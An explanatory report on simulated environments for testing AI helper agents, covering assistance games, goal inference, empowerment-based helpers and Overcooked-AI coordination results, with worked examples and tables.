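# Simulated environments for testing whether AI agents learn to help people, from Overcooked to household robots

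## Helping as a game in which only one player knows the goal

Researchers who want AI agents to help people usually test them first in simulated environments, such as kitchens, apartments, block-building games and care settings. The AI agent, called the helper, acts alongside a partner. The partner is either a real person or a simulated partner, a program that stands in for the person during training or testing. The two share a task, such as cooking a meal or setting a table, and the researchers measure how much better or faster it goes with the helper there.

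In some environments, the helper knows the goal from the start and only has to fit its actions to its partner's. In others, only the partner knows the goal, and the helper has to work it out from what the partner does or says. The usual mathematical model of helping under this uncertainty is the assistance game.

### Two cooks and two recipes

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a small cooking task. A person and a robot have bread, meat and tomatoes, from which they can make a sandwich or tomato soup. The person wants one of the two meals, and the robot does not know which. The sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, while the soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At every time step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient or do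 nothing.

The state is the situation at a given moment, here the number of units of each ingredient on the counter. An action is what a cook does in one step. The reward is a number given after the actions, here 1 if the cooks finish the meal the person wanted and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that turns what a player has seen into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task, from the empty counter to the finished or spoiled meal.

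Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward over the episode. In self-play, the agent trains with copies of itself, often older ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the standard terms Markov decision process (MDP) for a problem in which the agent sees the whole state, and partially observable MDP (POMDP) for one in which its observations leave some of the state hidden. In a POMDP, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possibility for the hidden part.

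### The formal definition

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its general form. The notation below follows *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). H stands for the human partner and R for the robot, or helper.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the set of states $s$ | unit counts for bread, meat, tomatoes |
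| $A^H, A^R$ | the actions open to partner and helper | prepare one unit, or do nothing |
| $\Theta$ | the set of possible goal parameters $\theta$ | sandwich, soup |
| $p(s_1, \theta)$ | the known distribution that supplies the first state and the goal | empty counter, each meal with probability ½ |
| $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$ | how the actions change the state | the counts rise by what the cooks prepared |
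| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the reward, the same for both players | 1 for the right meal |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | below 1, it makes a late meal worth less |

At the start of an episode, the environment draws an initial state $s_1$ and a goal $\theta$. Both players see $s_1$, but only the partner sees $\theta$. The partner's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can therefore depend on the goal, while the helper's policy $\pi_R(a^R_t \mid h_t)$ depends only on the history $h_t$, the list of all states and actions so far. The helper needs the history, not just the current state, because a tomato on the counter is strong evidence that the goal is soup if the partner put it there, but no evidence if the helper did.

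That history does not include rewards. A training algorithm can use rewards to improve the policy, but the helper cannot use them to infer the goal while it acts.

A pair of policies earns the joint expected return

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The sum is the total shared reward over the $T$ steps of an episode, with $\gamma^{t-1}$ shrinking rewards that arrive later. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything left to chance: the draw of the first state and the goal, the players' random choices, and the way the environment responds. Since the average runs over $\theta$, a robot that always cooks for soup does well in half of the episodes and badly in the other half. The formula includes no separate reward for learning the goal. Learning it helps only because the helper can then choose better actions, which is also why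 the partner may benefit from revealing it.

### When both players know the goal

If we remove $\theta$ from the reward, or show it to both players, the game becomes a common-payoff game, in which both players share one reward function and know what it is. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses this model for Overcooked-AI, a soup-making game in which both cooks know the order. Such games can still be hard. If both of our cooks know that the meal is soup and that it lacks one bread and one tomato, each can sensibly reach for the bread, which spoils the soup.

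The uncertainty here is about $\pi_H$, how the partner will act. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show when it is harmful. In the competitive one, an agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent heads for the branch worth 8, assuming that its partner will do its part, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. Self-play can make this problem worse, since agents that train together may settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the card game Hanabi that learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable.

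Uncertainty about the goal $\theta$ differs from uncertainty about how the partner will pursue it. In the cooking task, a robot could know exactly how a person makes each recipe but not which one she wants to make today. It could also know that she wants soup but not whether she will handle the tomatoes. Telling the robot the goal removes only the first kind of uncertainty. In this report, *goal inference* means working out $\theta$ from what the partner does or says, and *coordination* means fitting one's actions to the partner's when both know the goal.

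Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, point out that if the robot also knows the goal, the game reduces to an MDP for a single player who picks both actions at once. The best result in that MDP is an upper limit to compare against, though a generous one, because it assumes the players share a plan as well as a goal.

Hiding the goal does not remove coordination problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the optimal pair of policies is the best two players can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, which a robot in the real world has not done with the person it helps. There may also be several optimal pairs, with policies from one pair working poorly with those from another. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), which extends the game to players who see only part of the world, notes that the two can have different,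 equally good ways of communicating. An assistance game therefore usually tests goal inference along with some coordination, while a common-payoff game with a known reward cannot test goal inference.

### With a fixed partner, one player and a hidden variable

If the partner follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state $s$ and the goal $\theta$, its next move is a chance event in the environment, and only the helper has decisions to make. The helper's problem is then a POMDP with state $(s, \theta)$, in which $s is visible and $\theta$ is hidden and constant for the whole episode. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to 2020 work by Shah and colleagues. *NOPA* (2023), on assistants for simulated homes, uses nearly the same set-up, in which both agents see the whole world state and the helper must infer the main agent's goal.

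Each action of the partner changes the helper's belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

After seeing the person act, the robot gives more weight to the goals under which that action was likely. In the version of Malik and colleagues' cooking task where the person acts as if she were alone, she picks her first ingredient at random from those her recipe uses. Soup uses bread, meat and tomato, while a sandwich uses only bread and meat. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her choose bread, which had probability ½ under sandwich and ⅓ under soup, it raises the probability of a sandwich to 60%. That is still close to guessing, whereas a tomato would have shown that she was making soup. With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, a person and robot acting this way failed to make the right meal up to half the time.

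The update is only as good as the $\pi_H$ it uses, and here the two kinds of uncertainty become hard to separate. Lazarski and Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The person wants A and places a block at the side. If the robot gave A a probability $b$ beforehand, and assumes that she builds as she would alone, its new probability is at most $2b/(1+b)$, which is less than one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then finishes shape B, and no move available to her would have prevented it.

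A partner who takes the robot's reasoning into account can do better, but then the partner no longer follows a fixed policy and the problem is a game again. In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues computed for the two-recipe task, the person prepares a tomato first if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. The pair cooks the right meal every time.

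How much the partner matters shows up in their test with four recipes, where they averaged over robots trained with different models of the person. The pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the person signalled in this way. When she acted as if alone, they managed about 70% if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. That is a very large spread to get from changing the person's behaviour, and it is a reason to ask of any helper's score who, or what, played the partner. (Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people and found some signs that they do teach in this way, but they call it very preliminary.)

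Theorists have also begun to study the case where both players learn as they play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game repeated over many rounds, in which the preference may change from round to round. One difficulty is computational, because the number of policy pairs is exponential. The other is coordination, because two separate learners must end up with policies that match. The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and, over many rounds, approach at least a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

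### From doors and recipes to larger worlds

The hidden-goal model is older than the name "assistance game". Fern, Natarajan and colleagues treated a computer assistant's problem as a POMDP whose hidden part is the user's goal in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006). In a longer version with the same title, Fern and colleagues (2014) described the problem as a collection of MDPs, one per goal, in which the assistant acts in one MDP without being told which. They proved that solving the model exactly is as hard, in the worst case, as solving POMDPs in general. The hard cases in their proof are unusual because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. When people act sensibly towards a goal, simple shortcuts work well, such as choosing each action as if the goal would become known after the next step.

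They tried this on 12 computer science graduate students in two game-like environments. In the doorman domain, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, a door stays open for a single step, and the assistant tries to open the one the player will want. Two versions of the assistant cut the player's actions by 55% and 51% compared with the best possible play without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78% (the player always has to open the first door). These last two figures matter as much as the result because they show how much of the saving came from inferring the goal and how much any assistant could have achieved without doing so.

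In the kitchen domain, the player cooks one of several dishes from ingredients on two shelves, and the assistant can open doors, fetch, mix and heat. The 2006 version had seven recipes and saved the players about 40% of their actions. Fern and colleagues attributed the weaker result to the recipes, most of which shared ingredients. The player also had to make a trip back to the shelf if the assistant fetched the wrong item, so the assistant often waited. The 2014 version had eight recipes and reports savings of 64% and 54% for its two assistants. The better assistant was more willing to act before it was sure.

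All of this work treats the user as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a second player so that their model could include teaching. In one of their examples, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking all values of $\theta$ are equally likely. If the person considers only the value of her own items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips, probably by a lot, and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A model that treats the person's policy as fixed can't represent her choosing to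 teach the robot this way.

Solving the game required a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their game also reduces to a POMDP, but each action in it includes a complete plan for what the partner should do for each possible goal. There are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}|A^R|$ such actions. With two ingredients and the option to wait, that makes 27 actions for two recipes and 2,187 for six. When Malik and colleagues ran the standard exact method on this task, it took about four seconds for two recipes and more than six minutes for three, and ran out of memory with four. Their own method, which computes the person's best reply instead of searching through all her plans, solved six recipes in a third of a second.

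The early worlds were small largely because they had to be. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten or fewer possible goals in most earlier work, typically in small two-dimensional grids with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. With so few goals, a helper can consider every one and rule them out in turn, which is not much like guessing what a person wants from an assistant. They wanted an environment with too many goals to list but enough structure to learn from. It also had to include ways of helping that need different amounts of knowledge, such as digging a foundation, which anyone can do, and adding decorations, which requires knowing the plan. Finally, training agents in it had to take little enough compute for a university lab. They built the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, which has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

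Researchers still use small grids to study the inference itself. In *MindZero* (2026), a simulated person has to put together two blocks of particular colours, while a helper watches every move and comes up with its own guesses about which two. The helper saves the person little effort if it guesses late, but it works towards the wrong goal if it guesses early and is wrong.

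## Six properties that make an environment a test of helping

An environment can hide the partner's goal and still fail to test goal inference. A helper can do well without working out the goal if the goal is easy to guess, or if one kind of help is useful whatever the partner wants. The helper may also work out the goal too late to help.

For example, suppose a person is setting a table and a helper has time for one errand. She is equally likely to want a water glass or a wine glass, and the helper doesn't know which. Fetching the right glass saves her 8 steps, while fetching the wrong one adds 4. She needs a plate either way, and fetching it saves her 4 steps. The helper can also watch her for a while and then fetch the right glass, but this saves only 5 steps because the help comes later. The numbers are invented, but the simulated homes in *NOPA* include the same choice between glasses.

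An environment tests helping under goal uncertainty if it has six properties:

1. The goal varies, and the helper cannot see it.
2. The best help differs from goal to goal.
3. The partner's actions or words reveal the goal while help is still useful.
4. Wrong help has a cost.
5. No goal-blind strategy gains most of the benefit.
6. The score counts the partner's goal.

### What goes wrong without them

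If the person wanted a wine glass every time, the helper could learn to fetch one and save 8 steps without looking at her. Goals that vary only a little make nearly as poor a test. If she wants the wine glass nine times in ten, always fetching it saves 6.8 steps on average, which is more than the helper saves by watching her. Watching saves more than guessing only if she wants the likelier glass less than 75% of the time. One of the five task types in *NOPA* has just one goal, to put a remote control, a condiment and some chips on the coffee table, so the helper has nothing left to infer once it recognises the task.

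Hiding the goal can also turn an easy task into a very hard one. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, could easily build houses in their Minecraft game when it was given the plan. When only the simulated partner was given the plan, the standard version of PPO did nothing to help the partner.

Hiding the goal and changing it from episode to episode achieves nothing if the same help is best every time. If fetching the plate saved 9 steps, for example, even a helper that knew which glass the person wanted would fetch the plate, so knowing the goal would not improve its help.

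We can measure how much a partner's behaviour reveals about their goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define goal revelation as the information an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking out one of 100 equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits, but if those goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching can reveal at most one bit. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a goal may stay unclear: different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and different behaviours can have results that look the same. The first applies to the person in our example, who lays out the forks in the same way whichever glass she wants.

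The evidence also has to come early enough for the helper to act on it. If she fetched the glass last, the helper might learn which one she wanted only when it was in her hand. In the block-moving grid of *MindZero*, most of the models compared guessed the right pair of blocks only near the end of the task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved the partner no time, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block. But if the partner states the whole goal at the start, the helper has little left to infer.

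Wrong help needs a downside. Without one, a helper with enough time could fetch both glasses and let the person choose. The downside can be a direct penalty, such as the point that Laidlaw and colleagues subtract for a wrong block, or the loss of a better use of the time. The larger it is, the surer the helper needs to be. If the helper gives the wine glass a probability $p$, fetching it saves $8p - 4(1-p) = 12p - 4$ steps on average, which is more than the certain 4 steps from the plate only if $p$ is above two thirds. If fetching the wrong glass lost no steps, any $p$ above one half would be enough, so the helper could act on the slightest hint. A downside can also teach a helper to do nothing, if its early attempts are wrong often enough. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO learned to build little or nothing because most of the blocks it placed or broke early in training lost points.

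Now suppose the plate saved 7 steps. The right glass would still save 8, so the best help would still depend on the goal. But a helper that always fetched the plate would save 7 of the 8 possible steps, and one that stopped to watch the person would do worse. An environment like this mostly rewards knowing what people usually need.

The score should measure whether the helper's partner reaches her goal, or how fast. Counting the objects that the helper brings would reward the wrong object as much as the right one. Scoring the helper's guesses about her goal is better, but a helper can guess correctly without helping. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two possible goals, which gives a person what she is after 90% of the time. They then swap its outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces the result of the other. An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal from either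 version, but with the swapped interface she never gets what she wanted. The accuracy of a helper's guesses can still help explain its score.

### Four comparison runs

A helper's score means little unless it is compared with four other runs on the same tasks and with the same partner.

In the first run, the partner works alone. Speedup is the number of steps she needs alone divided by the number she needs with the helper, minus one, so calculating it requires this run. The run also shows when help does harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies assistants for simulated people who are still learning which of several options pays best. Assistance usually improved their results, but an assistant that ignored that they were learning could leave them worse off than no assistant.

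The oracle helper knows the true goal from the start. It should plan the same way as the helper under test, because otherwise the difference in their performance would reflect planning skill as well as knowledge of the goal.

The random-goal helper picks a random goal and pursues it. If it does about as well as the helper under test, pursuing the right goal hardly matters. It is a weak baseline, though, and in *MindZero*'s household task it slightly slowed the partner down.

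The goal-blind helper is harder to beat. It ignores what the partner does and says, and chooses the help that is best on average, given how likely each goal is. In our example, it fetches the plate.

| Run | What the helper does | Average steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Partner alone | nothing | 0 |
| Random-goal helper | fetches one of the glasses at random | 2 |
| Goal-blind helper | fetches the plate | 4 |
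| Helper under test | watches, then fetches the right glass | 5 |
| Oracle helper | fetches the right glass at once | 8 |

A researcher who compared the helper only with the random-goal run would be impressed by any score above 2, although always fetching the plate scores 4. The distance that matters is the one between the goal-blind helper and the oracle, because it is the most that knowing the goal can add. We can call it the goal gap and calculate how much of it a helper closes:

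$$\text{share of the goal gap closed} = \frac{\text{helper} - \text{goal-blind}}{\text{oracle} - \text{goal-blind}}$$

This measure is an illustration for this example, not a standard metric. Here it gives $(5-4)/(8-4) = 0.25$. The helper saves 5 of the 8 steps that the oracle saves, but its score is well below 5/8 because it could have saved 4 of those steps without looking at the person.

If fetching the plate saved 7 steps, even a helper that was good at watching would do best to fetch it. Its share would be $(7-7)/(8-7) = 0$, the same as for a helper that could not infer goals at all, so the score would not show the difference between them. A helper that watched anyway would save 5 steps and get a share of −2. With a gap of only 1 step, a small change in any of the scores also changes the share a lot, so it is best to report the gap alongside the share.

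In the doorman experiment by Fern and colleagues, the better assistant's share is $(55-25)/(78-25)$, or about 57%, if random door-opening is used as the goal-blind run. This is probably too high, because a proper goal-blind helper would know where the wood, food and gold were and could do better than random.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a stricter comparison than an oracle helper, which has to work with the partner it is given. Their measure, assistance regret, is the shortfall from the best pair of policies, and that pair can include a different partner.

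### Helping without guessing the goal

A goal-blind helper still needs to know which goals are likely. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tried to do without even that, by having the helper increase the person's control over her surroundings. They measure control by empowerment, which for a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions that the person could take, and $S_T$ is the state she would end up in. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that final state, and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different final states she can reach. A helper that raises her empowerment therefore preserves or widens her options.

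In one of their examples, a robot operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal may open B by mistake. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where blocks trap a simulated person and only the helper can move the blocks. The results below are for a person who starts in the centre with a block on each side. The step counts are averages over the trials in which she reached her goal.

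| Helper | Goal reached | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the helper moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and they stayed stuck until time ran out after 1,000 steps. The empowerment helper avoided getting stuck, and if we scored only whether the person reached her goal, it would match the oracle and the grid would appear to need no goal inference. But the oracle is more than twice as fast, which shows up only if we count steps. The same environment can therefore pass or fail as a test depending on what we score.

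They also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the site. Players succeeded in 17% of attempts when the copilot's training rewarded only landing, and in 33% when it also rewarded empowerment. To save computation, the researchers replaced true empowerment with the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights. The second copilot had learned to steady the lander, which is useful wherever the player wants to land. But it could also infer something about where she was heading from her last 20 commands, so the result doesn't show how well empowerment works without any evidence about the goal. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered even though the player wanted to land, because landing would leave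 her with fewer options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a condition under which empowerment should help. Suppose that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that she could eventually reach any state. Then, if we look far enough ahead,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e} J$$

where $J$ is her average reward over the possible goals and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses better actions. (In this version, $\mathcal{E}$ depends on how she actually behaves, not on the best way of choosing actions.) Raising empowerment therefore raises a minimum for her average reward. The first assumption is a strong one, because people's goals are not spread evenly: far more people want a plate on the table than in the fridge.

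The same paper tested an empowerment helper in three Overcooked kitchens with simulated partners. The helper scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for a helper that acted at random. The partner's goal in Overcooked is always to deliver soup, so these scores show that the method can produce useful help but not that it can replace goal inference.

Maximising empowerment is sometimes plainly the wrong thing to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps to act in. One helper gives her control of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals, and blocks everything that does. She can produce $8^3 = 512$ different sequences of events, which is 9 bits of empowerment. Another helper lets her reach any of the four goals but gives her only 3.7 bits. A helper that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, and she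 would never get what she wanted. Some goals also inherently limit a person's options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. Giving one person more control can also leave bystanders with less, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found.

Keeping options open works best for the parts of a task that nearly every goal requires. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this approach to coding assistants, which write the predictable code and leave the design decisions to the programmer. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that methods for correcting a person's individual movements work well without inferring the task but do not plan a series of subtasks. Household help often means bringing particular objects to particular places, which may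 be why an empowerment helper gave little speedup in *NOPA*'s simulated homes.

### Waiting, asking and starting with what is certain

A helper can also put off a decision until it knows more, or act in order to find out. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued that assistance games lead to this behaviour and that a common alternative, which they call reward learning, does not. In reward learning, one part of the system estimates what the person wants and another part acts on that estimate. In an assistance game, a single planner does both, so it can take into account what it expects to learn later.

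On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah explained the difference using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, asks her about the filling when she gets home, and finishes the pie. A system that must settle on an estimate of what she wants before it acts cannot make this plan. Alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't solve the problem either, because neither part takes into account what the other will do.

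Shah gave two further advantages. The robot can limit itself to questions whose answers will affect what it does. It might ask when Alice likes to have dinner, but it would ask where she would hide from aliens only if a landing became likely. It can also learn and help within the same episode. For example, it might start loading the dishwasher, notice that Alice is collecting ingredients for a pie, and get out the mixing bowl.

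These claims are about optimal helpers, which are rarely practical to compute. Some evidence suggests that training can produce similar behaviour. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, agents learned to seek information and answer questions when only one of them knew the task.

In the table-setting example, asking a question that took one step would let the helper save 7 steps instead of the 5 it saves by watching. With time for a second errand, it could save even more. It could fetch the plate first, see in the meantime which glass the person wanted, and then fetch that glass. If the glass still saved 8 steps, the total would be 12, as much as the oracle could save. An environment can test for these behaviours only if it lets the helper ask questions or gives it enough time for more than one errand.

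A helper that already knew the goal would have no reason to wait or ask, so these behaviours can be evidence of goal inference that the score alone might miss. But the PPO assistant in the Minecraft game also did nothing, so it matters whether a waiting helper starts to act once it has evidence of the goal. In one *NOPA* episode, the helper stands idle until its partner picks up a fork, then goes to get a plate before it knows which table she is setting.

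## Overcooked-AI and what its scores measure

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as much food as they can before time runs out. Carroll and colleagues built it because they wanted a game where coordination is hard but reinforcement learning still works well. It is now one of the most widely used environments for testing AI agents as partners for people, and researchers often take a high score as a sign that an agent cooperates well. But both cooks know what to make, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent can work out what someone wants.

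### One recipe and five kitchens

The kitchen is a grid with counters, pots, a serving station, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At every step, each cook picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions into a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving station. Each cook can carry only one thing at a time. A standard episode lasts 400 steps. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, so a score of 200 means they served ten soups.

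Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, most of them to cause a particular kind of trouble:

| Layout | The kitchen | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | one small shared space | the cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | each cook has a separate side, one better placed for onions and the other for serving | each cook should do the jobs that are quick from their side |
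| Coordination Ring | a narrow ring | the cooks block each other unless they go round the same way |
| Forced Coordination | a counter divides the onions and dishes from the pots and serving station | neither cook can make a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | a long loop around a central counter | passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round, but this isn't obvious |

Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and there is only one recipe. Human players also know the goal. In *CooT* (2025), for example, the researchers told them to serve as many orders as they could before the level ended. The goal-blind helper and the oracle helper from the table-setting example would be identical here, because the only likely goal is the true one. The goal gap is therefore zero in all five kitchens.

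A cook doesn't know how its partner plays. The partner may prefer one pot to the other, go around the ring clockwise, move slowly, or leave onions on the counter for someone else to pick up.

Carroll and colleagues also give a rough estimate of what one person can score without a partner. When they recorded pairs of people playing, they discarded games that scored below that estimate, which was about 220 points in Cramped Room and 180 in Counter Circuit. Those games lasted about 1,200 steps, so the equivalent scores for a standard episode are roughly 73 and 60. If a person and a helper score 60 together in Counter Circuit, the helper may have contributed nothing.

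### Agents that had only played with their own kind

To test agents without needing a person for every game, Carroll and colleagues trained models to imitate people. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and split the games into two sets. They trained a network on each set to predict what a person would do in a given situation, a method called behaviour cloning. One model could be used to train agents. The other, the human proxy, replaced the person in the tests, and most of the agents had not trained with it.

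The proxy is only a crude imitation of a person. The imitation models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. Most of the models played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but noticeably worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The main agents came from the following methods:

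- **Self-play:** an agent trained with PPO alongside copies of itself.
- **Population training:** three PPO agents trained with one another, and altered copies of the best replaced the worst.
- **Joint planning:** a planner worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and planned again once it saw what its partner had done.
- **Training with a human model:** a PPO agent practised with the first imitation model.

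Carroll and colleagues also tested the imitation model itself as a helper. They trained a "gold standard" PPO agent with the same proxy it would face in the test. This agent has the same role as an oracle helper, except that it has learned the partner's behaviour in advance rather than her goal.

They plotted the scores as bar charts without listing the numbers, but the ranking is clear. The self-play and population agents did very well with their own kind. With the proxy, they struggled to do even as well as the imitation model. The agent trained with a human model did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. The gold standard itself scored less than self-play agents did with their own copies, because the proxy is not a perfect cook. So only part of the drop was the agents' fault, though it was a large part. (A trial with real people found a similar but weaker pattern.)

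In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, and they stood waiting for a soup there while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

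In most kitchens, an agent trained with a competent human model from the start learned to let the model do all the work, because both cooks get the points no matter which one earns them. The researchers therefore trained their agent in self-play first and introduced the human model gradually.

Planning gave a similar result in the two kitchens where it was feasible. The joint planner scored higher when paired with itself than the self-play agents did when paired with themselves, but its score fell sharply with the proxy. Much of the drop seems to have occurred because it planned for a partner who moves efficiently, and people are much slower. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did well. A planner that used the other imitation model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

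Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn about people to work with them. They also considered a less interesting explanation, that an imitation model plays more erratically than a trained agent and so may just expose its partner to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely because population training should also make agents more robust but hadn't solved the problem, and because a planner can work out what to do in any situation but had trouble too. Still, they did not rule out that training on a wide enough range of states could recover most of the lost points.

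### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility by comparing self-play with cross-play, in which an agent plays with a partner trained separately by the same method. If the score drops in cross-play, the agents may have incompatible habits, such as going round the ring in opposite directions, or they may have compatible habits but get into situations that one of them has never seen.

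A small guessing game isolates the second problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one that lights up for a cat and one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is on and guesses the animal. Any button gives him the answer, so he and Alice don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons that his own Alice pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

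For Overcooked-AI, the researchers trained ten PPO agents in ordinary self-play and ten with more varied starting positions. In the second group, they let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state of the game, and then trained each agent with a copy of itself from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times. Two different agents never trained together, so they couldn't develop shared habits that way, and both groups had the same total amount of training. Average scores, rounded to whole points, were as follows:

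| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

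Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked-AI is therefore not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training. The evidence that unfamiliar states are the main cause is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. The gap shrank by 58% in Counter Circuit but by only 40% in Coordination Ring, which seems too little to support that explanation there.

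But the gap is misleading in Coordination Ring, because the new training also raised the self-play score by 55 points. The cross-play score more than doubled, ending only 16 points below the ordinary agents' self-play score. Unfamiliar states therefore seem to explain most of the original failure there too.

The remaining 71 points probably have another cause. Some of the agents had found a faster strategy that earned about 300 points with a copy of themselves, but they couldn't rely on a different partner to use it. Two agents that prefer opposite directions will also get in each other's way, however many situations they have practised. More varied training might narrow the gap further, but average gaps of 71 points in one kitchen and 44 in another are too large to dismiss as noise when a soup is worth 20.

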